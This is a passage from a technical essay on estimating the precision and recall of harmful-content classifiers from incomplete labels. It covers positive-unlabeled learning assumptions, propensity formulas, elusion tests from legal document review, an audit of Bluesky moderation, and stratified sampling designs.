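$$P(\tilde{y} = 1 \mid x) = p \times P(y = 1 \mid x).$$

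A model trained to predict which messages have labels then ranks messages in the same order as one trained to predict harm, and dividing its output by $p$ gives the probability of harm. As explained earlier, measured recall is also right on average. But the assumption doesn't determine $p$, since weeks A and B both satisfy it, so precision remains unknown.

User reports, review queues and word filters all violate the assumption that every harmful message is equally likely to be labelled, because each finds some harmful messages more easily than others. The assumption would hold if moderators labelled a random sample of all messages. They would then also know which messages in the sample were harmless, and wouldn't need methods designed for data in which only harmful messages are labelled.

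The assumption can't be refuted from the labels alone either. Suppose 20% of messages with a slur are labelled as harassment, compared with 2% of insults without one. Moderators may be searching for slurs. But labelling could also be random, with a propensity of 0.2, if every message with a slur is harassment and only a tenth of the other insults are. A test of the assumption, such as the one in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), therefore needs a further assumption about what harmful messages look like.

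### Labels that depend on the message

A weaker assumption, confusingly called "selected at random", lets the propensity vary only with a message's recorded features. In Bekker and Davis's example, a sick patient's chance of being diagnosed depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socioeconomic status. For harmful messages, the features could include audience size, whether the group is private, and the score from the platform's existing classifier.

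A propensity that depends on a message's features is much more believable than a constant one, but we still can't tell from the labels how many harmful messages each group of similar messages contains. Ten labels from private groups could be 10 out of 12 harmful messages or 10 out of 1,000. The features also have to include anything that affects both labelling and flagging. If moderators review whatever the old classifier scored highly, a propensity model based only on audience size will give the wrong recall for a new classifier that flags similar messages.

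In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out that labelled examples are often the more obvious ones. They found that allowing for this bias during training produced better classifiers, even when they didn't know how the labelled examples had been chosen. A developer can use this to train a better classifier, but still has to measure its precision.

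A stricter version assumes that the propensity always rises with how clearly harmful a message looks. For example, a slur is more likely to be labelled than a polite threat. If this assumption holds, the harmful messages a classifier flags usually have a higher propensity than those it misses, so measured recall is too high. The assumption fails for a post that openly encourages self-harm in a private group whose members all approve. It also fails if a filter deletes the most blatant messages before anyone can label them.

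### A region where everything is harmful

To choose between weeks A and B, an evaluator could look for a set of messages that are all certainly harmful. Suppose 50 messages on the platform contain the same text urging people to hurt themselves. If 10 of them have labels, the propensity is 0.2. If labelling is random, the 200 labels then stand for 1,000 harmful messages, so this is week A.

Every message in the set has to be harmful, and the set has to be typical of harmful messages. If 25 of the 50 messages quote the text to warn others about it, the true propensity is 10 out of 25, or 0.4, rather than 0.2, and the evaluator's estimate of total harm is twice what it should be. The second condition is probably harder to meet, because a text that everyone recognises as harmful is also one that people report. Suppose 40 of the 50 messages have labels, but only 160 of the other 950 harmful messages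 do. The evaluator would calculate a propensity of 0.8 and estimate that there were 250 harmful messages instead of 1,000.

Irreducibility is the weakest assumption in Bekker and Davis's list that still identifies prevalence under random labelling. It means that no share of the harmless messages has the same distribution as the harmful ones. Prevalence is then the largest share of all messages that could have the same distribution as the labelled harmful ones.

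Grooming probably violates this assumption, because a groomer's early messages resemble those of a friend or relative. The resulting overestimate can be huge when harm is rare. If 1,000 messages in a million are harmful and 1% of the harmless ones have the same mix of wording as the harmful ones, this method would give an estimate of about 11,000 harmful messages.

### Precision from an assumed prevalence

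Jain, White and Radivojac express precision in terms of prevalence:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{recall}}{\text{share of messages flagged}}.$$

With random labelling, recall is the share of labelled messages that the classifier flags, which is 0.5 here. The classifier flags 0.1% of all messages, so a prevalence of 0.1% gives week A's precision of 0.50, and a prevalence of 0.025% gives week B's 0.125. Estimating prevalence instead of propensity doesn't avoid the problem, because either number determines the other.

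Sometimes prevalence is known from another source. Claesen and colleagues use the example of diabetes, where insurance records omit many undiagnosed patients but published medical studies give the disease's prevalence. Such figures are scarce for harm, and most rare harms have none. HateDay provides one for hate speech on Twitter on a single day, but there is little reason to expect the same figure on another platform.

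Claesen and colleagues' method sorts examples by classifier score and assumes that hidden positives are spread through the ranking in the same way as labelled ones. Given the number of hidden positives, it estimates how many lie above each threshold, with a margin to allow for having few labels. They tested it on 40,000 examples from a forest dataset, half of them positive, after hiding 95% of the positive labels at random. When they assumed a hidden share within 20% of the truth, the estimated range closely followed the true curves, although it was wider for precision than for the ROC curve. A platform's guess at the prevalence of grooming could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and estimated precision would then be wrong by the same factor.

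Jain, White and Radivojac concluded from tests on 12 public datasets that their corrections worked, but they also drew the labelled positives at random. Both experiments therefore show that the arithmetic works when labelling is random, but not how far off the answers are when it isn't.

Later work suggests that incomplete labels also affect which version of a classifier a developer chooses. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) compares algorithms under different criteria for choosing the final model. In one test on images of handwritten digits, one algorithm's precision was 78.0%, 85.5% or 89.0%, depending on the criterion. Its recall varied less, from 93.7% to 97.2%.

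### A formula based on frequency

Extreme multi-label classification has hundreds of thousands of categories, so estimating each propensity separately is impractical. In their 2016 paper, Jain and colleagues proposed calculating it from the number of labels in the category. If $N$ is the number of items and $N_j$ the number with a label for category $j$, then

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + C\,(N_j + B)^{-A}}, \qquad C = (\ln N - 1)(B + 1)^A.$$

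$A$ and $B$ are constants fitted to the application. A category's propensity rises with the number of labels it has. For 1.8 million Wikipedia articles, the formula gives a propensity of 0.17 for a category with 10 labels and 0.86 for one with 10,000.

To fit the constants, Jain and colleagues needed a way to count missing labels. Wikipedia arranges its categories in a hierarchy, so they assumed that an article in "1300 in Italy" also belongs in "14th century in Italy". Ten articles had the broader label and 45 had only a narrower one, which gives a propensity of 10/55, or 0.18. They repeated this for every category with more than four others beneath it, averaged the results over groups of 20 categories with similar numbers of labels, and got $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0.4$.

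On Amazon, the task was to predict which products customers would buy together. Jain and colleagues counted the items customers had bought with each product and used "also viewed" lists to estimate what else they might have bought with it. This gave $A = 0.6$ and $B = 2.6$. For datasets without such information, they recommended the averages, $A = 0.55$ and $B = 1.5$.

These defaults became common. *Propensity-scored Probabilistic Label Trees* (Wydmuch, Babbar and colleagues, 2021) used them for three of its six datasets. On AmazonCat-13K, adjusting predictions for the propensities raised the weighted precision of the top prediction from 50.0% to 66.8% and lowered its ordinary precision from 93.4% to 88.0%. If missing labels are the only concern, whether this improved the classifier depends entirely on whether the formula is right.

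### What is wrong with the formula

Three of that paper's four authors later helped write the 2022 critique by Schultheis and colleagues. One of their objections is that copying a dataset changes the propensities. If every item appears twice, each label is as likely to be missing as before, but $N_j$ doubles and the propensity rises. With enough copies it approaches 1.

The same thing happens when a platform collects more data. With the default constants, a category with 50 labels in one week's million messages has a propensity of 0.29. After ten similar weeks it has 500 labels in ten million messages, and the formula gives 0.55. The correction to precision falls from a factor of 3.4 to 1.8, although moderators still miss the same share of harmful messages.

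Schultheis and colleagues also tried to repeat the Wikipedia fit. Only about 40,000 of the 500,000 categories had enough subcategories to qualify, and about 300,000 had none, so the method could never find a missing label for those 300,000. The method also overestimates propensities, because labels can be missing in ways the hierarchy doesn't reveal. Categories with similar numbers of labels had widely different propensities. These faults may help explain the "precision" of 326% on Amazon-670K, which Jain and colleagues' normalisation had hidden.

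A better way to judge the formula is to compare it with propensities measured from a controlled sample, which Yahoo's R3 dataset makes possible. Most of its song ratings come from users who chose what to rate, but 5,400 users also rated ten songs picked at random from 1,000. The random ratings show how popular each song really is. If 20% of users like a song but only 1% have a recorded like for it in the ordinary data, its propensity is 0.05.

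Schultheis and colleagues trained classifiers with propensities from several sources and tested them on random ratings:

| Source of propensities | Precision of top suggestion | Precision of top five | Mean squared error of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.8% | 51.2% | 1,664 |
| Frequency formula, default constants | 66.0% | 52.0% | 1,557 |
| Frequency formula, fitted to random ratings | 48.6% | 40.5% | 1,260 |
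| Best other curve, fitted to random ratings | 71.2% | 54.0% | 517 |
| Measured directly for each song | 73.7% | 59.6% | (reference) |

Measuring each song's propensity directly gave the best classifier. Its lead over the best fitted curve was within the margin of error for the top suggestion but clear for the top five. The default formula was better than no correction, which fits Jain and colleagues' own finding that training with wrong propensities can be better than ignoring missing labels. But its weights were almost as far from the measured ones as weights that assume no labels are missing.

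Wrong propensities are more dangerous in evaluation. The experiment with mismatched propensities in the previous section was one of eight that Schultheis and colleagues ran, across four datasets and two ways of deleting labels. Weighting the test labels by the correct propensities identified the classifier with the more precise top prediction in all eight experiments, while weighting by the wrong ones did so in only two.

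In all eight comparisons, testing with the wrong weights favoured the classifier trained with them. A team that uses the same wrong formula for training and testing could therefore see its results improve every time it relied more heavily on that formula.

### What the formula would get wrong for harm

For a category with exactly one label, $A$ and $B$ cancel and the weight, $1/p_j$, is $\ln N$. Categories with more labels get smaller weights, so in a million messages no label can have a weight above about 14. Each label in the earlier example of bullying in private groups should have a weight of 200, which the formula can't produce with any choice of constants.

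The estimate also depends on how finely a platform divides its categories. Suppose a platform has 5,000 harassment labels in a million messages. With the default constants, the formula gives an estimate of about 6,000 harassing messages in total. If the platform splits harassment into ten types with 500 labels each, the ten estimates add up to about 8,500, even though the messages and the moderators' work are the same.

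Labels for a harm can also become more common whether the propensity rises or falls. If a platform makes its report button easier to find, a larger share of harm gets labelled, so the propensity rises. If a harassment campaign overwhelms the moderators, the number of labels may rise while the propensity falls. The formula does not distinguish these cases. It is at least plausible that Wikipedia editors remember popular categories more easily, but the labelling of harm depends more on who sees the message and whether they object.

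### Learning propensities and harm together

Some methods try to estimate propensities and the probability of harm at the same time, using only the incomplete labels. The version that Schultheis and colleagues tested, which Teisseyre and colleagues had proposed, models the chance of a label as

$$P(\tilde{y}_j = 1 \mid x) = p_j \times f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the estimated probability that the item belongs to category $j$. The method adjusts $p_j$ and $f_j$ together until their product fits the labels.

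This method does not escape the identification problem, because it works only by restricting the form of $f_j$. In effect, it assumes that there is a region where every message is harmful. Suppose the share of messages with labels rises as they look more like known harm, then levels off at 20%. A model that treats the clearest cases as almost certainly harmful will estimate a propensity of 0.2. But the plateau would look the same if only a quarter of those messages were harmful and moderators labelled 80% of the harmful ones.

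The method still did fairly well on the Yahoo data, where the top suggestion was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.8% without correction. It found roughly the right pattern of propensities but overestimated them. Overestimated propensities would make a platform underestimate its harmful content, so the method seems safer for training a harm classifier than for reporting its precision.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

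An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these propensities can report a range. In the opening example, precision must lie between 0.10 and 1. Recall can't exceed 0.91, because the classifier missed at least 100 harmful messages and caught at most 1,000. Recall could be as low as 0.0001 in the absurd case where every unflagged message is harmful.

Even rough knowledge narrows these ranges. Suppose moderators are confident that between 10% and 40% of the harmful examples the classifier flags get a label, and that the same range holds for the harmful examples it misses. Precision is then at least 0.25, and recall is between 0.2 and 0.8. If they also have good reason to think that labelling is unrelated to flagging, recall is 0.5, but precision could still be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

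A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the platform will keep the classifier if its recall is at least 0.3, and measured recall is 0.5. By the odds formula, the decision would not change unless flagged harm is more than 2.3 times as likely as unflagged harm to be labelled. This would be reassuring if the labels came from an audit unrelated to the classifier, but much less so if they came from the classifier's own review queue, where the ratio in the earlier example was 18.

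The choice between two classifiers can also depend on the assumed prevalence. Suppose labelling is random. Classifier A flags 1,000 messages, including 50% of the labelled harmful messages. Classifier B flags 2,000, including 70% of them.

| Assumed harmful messages | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
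| 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Classifier A has the higher F1 if there are fewer than 1,500 harmful messages, and B does if there are more. Bekker and Davis describe a common substitute for F1, the square of recall divided by the share of messages flagged, which doesn't require prevalence. A scores 250 on it and B scores 245, whatever the prevalence, so an evaluator who used it would not learn that the F1 ranking depends on the unknown number of harmful messages.

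Claesen and colleagues report a similar reversal for the area under the ROC curve. One model scored lower than another (72.5% against 73.2%) when the researchers treated all unlabelled examples as negative, but higher (75.5% against 74.7%) when they assumed that a tenth of those examples were positive. This is surprising because the earlier formula for the area adjusts both models in the same way and would give 75.0% and 75.8%. The reversal probably comes from how their method assigns the hidden positives rather than from prevalence itself.

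### Filling in the missing labels

Worst-case ranges give every possibility equal weight, however unlikely. Dervovic and Cashmore found such ranges too wide to use and proposed a method that weights the possibilities by how likely they are. It estimates the probability that each unlabelled example is positive, fills in all the missing labels at random according to those probabilities, and calculates precision or recall. Repeating the random filling and calculation many times produces a distribution of plausible values. They also give a faster version that uses a normal curve instead of repeated draws.

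The probabilities come from the classifier's own scores after calibration, which adjusts them so that, for instance, about 20% of examples scored 0.2 are positive. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that the normal approximation still holds when the calibrated probabilities are somewhat noisy but right on average.

They tested the method on six public datasets, including bank marketing, credit and income data, with 20 test runs on each. In every run they hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels and compared the method with ignoring the unlabelled examples. With 30% hidden at random, the method reduced the typical error in recall from 1.5 percentage points to about 1.1, and in precision from 1.8 to 1.5. The method needed calibrated probabilities for the missing labels, and when they gave every missing label a 50% chance of being positive, the error in recall rose to 10 points.

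They also hid labels unevenly, so that positives made up from 10% to 90% of the unlabelled examples. The method was then less accurate, and for recall it did worse than ignoring the unlabelled examples. This is discouraging for harm classifiers, because harm labels are rarely missing at random and recall is the harder figure to get.

These datasets also had known negatives and at least 70% of their labels. In the opening example, 99.98% of messages have no label and no message is confirmed harmless. A calibrator trained on those records would estimate how often messages get labels, not how often they are harmful. Since 10% of flagged messages have labels, it would give each of the other 900 about a 10% chance of being harmful. The estimated precision would then be 0.19, with a 95% range of roughly 0.17 to 0.21. True precision is 0.50 in week A and 0.125 in week B, so the range would exclude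 both.

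## Estimating recall from a random sample of unflagged content

An evaluator could tell week A from week B by labelling a random 200 of the 1,000 flagged messages. About 100 of the 200 would be harmful in week A, and about 25 in week B. The harmful share of this sample estimates precision. Recall also depends on how much harm the classifier missed, which the evaluator can estimate by labelling a random sample of unflagged messages. Neither estimate requires a guess about how often users or moderators label harm, because the evaluator labels both samples from scratch.

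### Combining the two samples

Suppose the classifier flags $N_F$ messages and leaves $N_U$ unflagged. The evaluator labels $n_F$ flagged messages and finds $h_F$ harmful ones, then labels $n_U$ unflagged messages and finds $h_U$ harmful ones. Scaling each result up to the whole group gives

$$\widehat{TP} = N_F \times \frac{h_F}{n_F}, \qquad \widehat{FN} = N_U \times \frac{h_U}{n_U}, \qquad \text{estimated recall} = \frac{\widehat{TP}}{\widehat{TP} + \widehat{FN}}.$$

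In the self-harm category, if 100 of 200 sampled flagged messages were harmful, we would estimate that the classifier caught about 500 harmful messages. A sample of 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged messages should contain about five harmful ones, which would mean it missed about 500. The estimated recall is then 0.50, which matches the true recall.

The calculation is a form of inverse-propensity weighting. Each harmful message in the flagged sample counts five times, and each one in the unflagged sample counts about 100 times. The evaluator chose the selection probabilities behind these weights, so they don't need to be estimated. A message in a private group that nobody would ever report has the same chance of selection as any other unflagged message.

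The method covers only messages that the evaluator can sample. If a platform deletes flagged posts and keeps no copies, nobody can check how many were harmful. Wei and colleagues had this problem when they estimated how many personal attacks Reddit's moderators removed from six forums. They labelled a stratified sample of visible comments, but records of removed comments were incomplete, so they assumed that every removal was a correctly identified personal attack. This assumption gives an upper limit on recall.

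On the politics forum, the upper limit on recall was about 10%, which is low enough to be informative. On a legal advice forum it was 84%, because moderators had removed 7.7% of comments and only 1.5% of the visible ones were personal attacks. However, those moderators also remove off-topic comments. If only a tenth of the removed comments were personal attacks, recall would be about 36%.

### What five harmful messages can show

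Suppose moderators check all 1,000 flagged self-harm messages and find that 500 are harmful. The only remaining uncertainty is how many harmful messages the classifier missed. If the sample of 10,000 contains five harmful messages, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the rate among unflagged messages runs from 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000. Finding five or more would be very unlikely if the true rate were below that range, as would finding five or fewer if it were above. The classifier therefore missed between about 160 and 1,170 harmful messages, and its recall is between 0.30 and 0.76.

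The estimate could easily have been quite different:

| Harmful messages found in 10,000 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.41–0.95 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.76 |
| 8 | 799 | 0.38 | 0.24–0.59 |

There is about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer, or eight or more.

Labelling only 200 of the flagged messages would hardly widen these intervals. The standard error of the number caught would be about 7%, compared with 45% for the number missed. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into unflagged messages.

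A single random sample of all messages is also valid, but it ignores what the evaluator already knows about the flagged ones. A sample of 10,000 should contain ten harmful self-harm messages, of which the classifier flagged five. The exact confidence interval for a recall of five out of ten is 0.19 to 0.81.

With small samples, the two-sample estimate also tends to be too high. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among 100,000 unretrieved documents. True recall is 0.25, but if an evaluator labels 100 documents from each group, the estimate averages 0.31, because finding too few missed documents raises the estimate more than finding too many lowers it. About one time in 20, the sample contains no missed documents and the estimate is 1.0.

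As Webber points out, this gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to label too little. An evaluator who labelled only 1,000 unflagged messages for self-harm would have a 61% chance of finding no self-harm and reporting perfect recall. An evaluator who also reports an interval gains much less from a small sample.

The most familiar 95% confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, has a margin of zero when the sample contains no harm. Webber shows that for samples of 20, these intervals contain the true rate only 85% of the time on average. Exact intervals contain it 98% of the time, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. For recall, Webber recommends a Bayesian method whose intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in every scenario tested.

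### When the sample contains no harm

For trafficking, the classifier misses 40 messages among nearly a million. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain 0.4 of them on average, so there is a 67% chance that it contains none.

A result of zero still limits how many the classifier could have missed. If a share $p$ of unflagged messages are harmful, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1 - p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% satisfies

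$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1 - p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1 - p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a random sample of $n$ messages contains no harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 labelled messages from a million unflagged ones include no trafficking, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed trafficking messages. The classifier caught 10, so its recall could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.

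Finding one harmful message would give an estimated recall of 0.09, and finding two would give 0.05. With this sample size, no result gives an estimate close to the true recall of 0.20.

### How many labels are enough

Wei and colleagues calculate the sample needed to estimate a rate $p$ to within a chosen percentage of itself. If $r$ is that margin as a fraction, such as 0.2, then

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1 - p)}{r^2\,p}.$$

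They give these figures for 95% confidence:

| Harmful share of the content sampled | Labels for ±20% | Labels for ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,941 | 383,762 |

For a margin of 20%, the sample has to contain roughly 96 harmful examples, however rare the harm is. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

About 1 in 2,000 unflagged messages in the running example encourage self-harm, so the formula gives 192,000 labels. Since that is a fifth of the week's messages, a standard correction for sampling from a limited population reduces it to about 161,000. The resulting range for recall would be about 0.45 to 0.56. For trafficking, the formula gives 2.4 million labels, which is more than the number of messages, and the correction reduces this to about 706,000. Spreading the work over time wouldn't help much. At 10,000 labels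 a week, the platform would need nearly five years to find 96 missed trafficking messages, and the classifier and the recruiters' methods would have changed by then.

The method is much more practical for common harms. After Wei and colleagues applied their ten-keyword filter, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. By the same formula, about 2,250 labels would be enough to estimate that share to within 20% of its true value, which they calculate would put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. Sampling more heavily where harm is likely can further reduce the number of labels needed.

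### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have used samples of this kind for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, reviewers read those near the top, and they stop when they find few more relevant ones. An elusion test then checks a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to Roitblat's *Search and Information Retrieval Science* (2007).

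*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that stating the sample size would be more direct than quoting its margin. The objection is even stronger for rare harms. In the running example, two percentage points is about 20,000 unflagged messages, but the classifier missed only 500 self-harm messages. A sample of 2,399 would contain about one of them, with a 30% chance of containing none.

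Elusion tests can also leave out part of what a review missed. Documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected are not in the unread pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

| | Judged relevant | Judged irrelevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
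| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column and counts all 250,000 documents judged relevant as correct, which gives a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives a recall of 37% (225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents). ACEDS also reports a real case from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample gave a recall of 100%, while a blinded check of the whole collection gave 64%.

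In an American case about insulin prices, the company Express Scripts proposed a test that excluded documents that had gone through quality control. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), the judge was concerned that the results could be "opaque and potentially unreliable" and ordered a sample from the full set. A platform would make the same mistake if it measured the recall of its whole moderation process without sampling posts that the classifier flagged and moderators then cleared.

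Elusion tests can also be biased by the people who label the sample. Harbison and colleagues studied a review for an Irish lawsuit involving more than 300 million documents. They argue that reviewers who know they are checking rejected documents have an incentive to find little, because each relevant document they find lowers the estimated recall of their own side's search. In six categories, they compared elusion tests on a commercial tool with a broader test that also sampled documents already reviewed. When the original reviewers did the elusion test, it gave a higher recall than the broader test in five of the six categories, with estimates of 0.91 and 0.59 respectively in one of them.

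Using other reviewers made the recall estimates vary more but did not reliably lower them. In one category, recall was 0.89 with the original reviewers and 0.15 with new ones. An evaluator of a harm classifier can at least remove any incentive to label flagged and unflagged messages differently by mixing them and not telling labellers which are which.

### The audit of Bluesky

The 2026 audit by Singh and colleagues applied random sampling to a working moderation system. Two of the researchers judged each of the 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones, and a third resolved their disagreements.

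Precision was 0.837 on the labelled posts. Recall was 0.222 on the random posts, where Bluesky had flagged six of the 27 harmful ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for recall is about 0.09 to 0.42, so Bluesky probably misses most harmful posts, but the sample is too small to tell whether it catches 10% of them or 40%.

Recall differed greatly between types of harm. Bluesky had caught six of the ten harmful posts in categories that it labels mostly by machine, but none of the 17 in categories that depend on manual labelling. Recall in the manually labelled categories could still be as high as about 16%, the upper limit given by the exact version of the rule of three.

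The platform's totals allow a more precise estimate. Singh and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, of which Bluesky had labelled 11.9 million. Precision weighted by the number of flags suggests that about 95% of the labelled posts were harmful, so Bluesky caught about 11.3 million harmful posts. In the random sample, 21 of the 994 unlabelled posts were harmful, which implies about 24 million missed posts. Two-sample recall is therefore about 0.32, with a range of roughly 0.24 to 0.43 from sampling the unlabelled posts. This is higher than the 0.222 from the random sample alone, partly because that sample of 1,000 contained six labelled posts when about ten would be expected.

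The same calculation gives a much lower figure for the manual categories. Bluesky applied about 400,000 of these labels in 2025, while the 17 harmful posts in the random sample imply about 19 million missed posts. Even if every label was correct, recall was about 2%. This figure is rough because the labels cover two more months than the posts, and a post can be hard to assign to one category.

All these estimates depend on the annotators' judgements. The first two annotators agreed on 91% of the 2,000 posts. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for such a subjective task, but they still disagreed on 173 posts, and the recall estimate depends on only 27 posts. If the annotators had judged ten more unlabelled posts harmful, estimated recall would have been 0.16, and with ten fewer it would have been 0.35.

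Missing context probably affected the estimates of both precision and recall. The annotators often noted that they needed to see the conversation around a reply. They upheld 91% of Bluesky's labels on posts that started a thread but only 72% on replies, partly because replies were more often labelled for rudeness, which is harder to judge. If Bluesky flagged a reply that seems harmless on its own but is part of a harassment campaign, the reply would count as a false positive, making the precision estimate too low. If Bluesky missed it, the annotators would not count it as harmful, making the recall estimate too high.

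The recall estimate could instead be too low, because the sample excludes posts that were taken down before the researchers could collect them. If Bluesky had correctly removed many harmful posts by then, its true recall was higher.

### Searching among posts similar to flagged ones

The random sample contained only four harmful posts that Bluesky's automatic system had missed, too few to show why. To find more, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled single-image posts from the automated categories. For each one, they searched 40 million posts for the most similar unlabelled image post, using a model that represents text and images as lists of numbers.

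They ran Bluesky's published rules on these 336 similar posts, and the rules flagged 47. Two annotators checked the other 289 and judged 36 harmful, so about one in eight was a miss, compared with four in 1,000 in the random sample. The annotators' agreement was lower than before, with a kappa of 0.63, as one might expect for posts that closely resemble harmful ones.

The search produced enough examples to identify two kinds of failure. Of the 36 posts, 22 had scores below Bluesky's thresholds. In the other 14, the image classifier gave high scores to visual concepts that Bluesky's rules don't cover, because the rules use only 16 of the classifier's 128 outputs. Catching those 14 would require new rules rather than lower thresholds.

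The 36 misses are 10.7% of the similar posts, which were chosen for their resemblance to flagged ones and were mostly harmless. Singh and colleagues describe this figure as a lower bound on the recall that the automatic system loses, but recall loss is the share of all harmful posts that the system misses. The search shows that the system missed particular harmful posts, but it doesn't put a limit on recall. It is also unlikely to find harm that looks unlike anything Bluesky already flags, and it did not cover text-only posts or the categories that moderators label by hand.

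## Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

The search among Bluesky posts that resembled flagged ones found misses far more often than the random sample did. But its results couldn't be used to estimate recall, because most posts had no chance of being picked. An evaluator can keep much of the benefit by setting every message's selection probability in advance, high for suspicious messages and low for the rest. As in the two-sample method, each harmful message in the sample then gets a weight of one divided by its selection probability.

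### Splitting messages into groups by score

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the unflagged messages into groups, or strata, and labels a random sample from each. Suppose group $k$ has $N_k$ messages, a share $p_k$ of them are harmful, and labellers find $h_k$ harmful messages among the $n_k$ they check. Then

$$\widehat{FN} = \sum_k N_k\,\frac{h_k}{n_k}, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_k N_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}.$$

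For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when $n_k$ is proportional to $N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. A group should therefore get more labels if it is large or if its labels are hard to predict because $p_k$ is close to 1/2.

In the running example, the self-harm classifier leaves 999,000 messages unflagged and misses 500 harmful ones. Suppose a second model scores the unflagged messages, and the top 1% by score contains 400 of the 500. About 4% of the 9,990 messages in this top group are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of the other 989,010. With 10,000 labels, the evaluator could divide the work in several ways:

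| Design | Labels in top group | Labels in the rest | Harmful messages found, on average | Standard deviation of estimated number missed | Standard deviation of estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 9,900 | 5 | 223 | 0.11 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 201 | 143 | 0.07 |
| Best split | 1,645 | 8,355 | 67 | 119 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes that moderators have checked every flagged message. A random sample would need about 35,000 labels to match the best split.

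The best split puts 84% of the labels in the low-scoring group, even though labellers will find almost no harmful messages there, because each one they find represents 118 messages, compared with six in the top group. The low-scoring group still accounts for 84% of the remaining variance under this split, compared with 96% under the equal split. More labels in the top group would hardly help. An evaluator who labelled the whole top group would find its 400 harmful messages, have ten labels left for everything else, and probably report a recall of 0.56 instead of 0.50.

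A better score would help more because it would leave fewer harmful messages in the low-scoring group. If the top 1% contained 490 of the 500 missed messages, the standard deviation under the best split would fall to about 53.

The estimate is also less reliable than its standard deviation suggests. Under the best split, there is a 43% chance that labellers find no harm in the low-scoring group. The evaluator would then estimate that the classifier missed about 400 messages. Applying the variance formula to that sample would treat the low-scoring group as entirely harmless and give a 95% interval of roughly 305 to 495, which excludes the true figure. The rule of three avoids this mistake because it allows for up to 355 harmful messages in the low-scoring group.

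For trafficking, stratifying isn't enough to estimate recall precisely. If the top 1% again held 80% of the missed messages, the best split of 10,000 labels would give an estimate of the 40 misses with a standard deviation of 34. That is better than the 63 from random sampling, but recall could still plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 0.6.

### Choosing the split without knowing the answer

The best way to split labels between groups depends on how much harm each group contains, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues therefore labelled a small pilot sample from each group first and used the results to allocate the remaining labels.

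They tested the method on the news comments that their ten-keyword filter had left up. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to score comments for toxicity, sorted the comments into eight equal-sized groups by score, and labelled 50 from each as a pilot. The table shows how many labels they needed to estimate the toxic share of the remaining comments to within 20% of its true value.

| Method | Labels needed |
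|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,247 |
| Eight groups scored by a simple model based on single words | 1,242 |
| Eight groups scored by RoBERTa | 940 |
| RoBERTa, with groups and split chosen using the true labels | 353 |

Wei and colleagues describe the saving as up to half, and in this test it was 58%. The last row isn't achievable in practice, but it shows how much of the possible saving an evaluator loses by not knowing where the harm is. The pilot alone took 400 of the 940 labels. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 11,000 labelled comments used to train RoBERTa. A platform that already has a second model doesn't need to count those, but one that had to build a model just for this would use more labels than it saved.

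A pilot of 50 examples per group is too small for very rare harm. To avoid giving any group zero labels, Wei and colleagues added one imaginary harmful example and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot. In the self-harm example, the low-scoring group would then appear about 2% harmful, almost 200 times the true rate, and would get 98% of the labels. The standard deviation would be about 181, worse than splitting the labels equally. Wei and colleagues also found that they needed larger pilots and fewer groups when harm was rarer.

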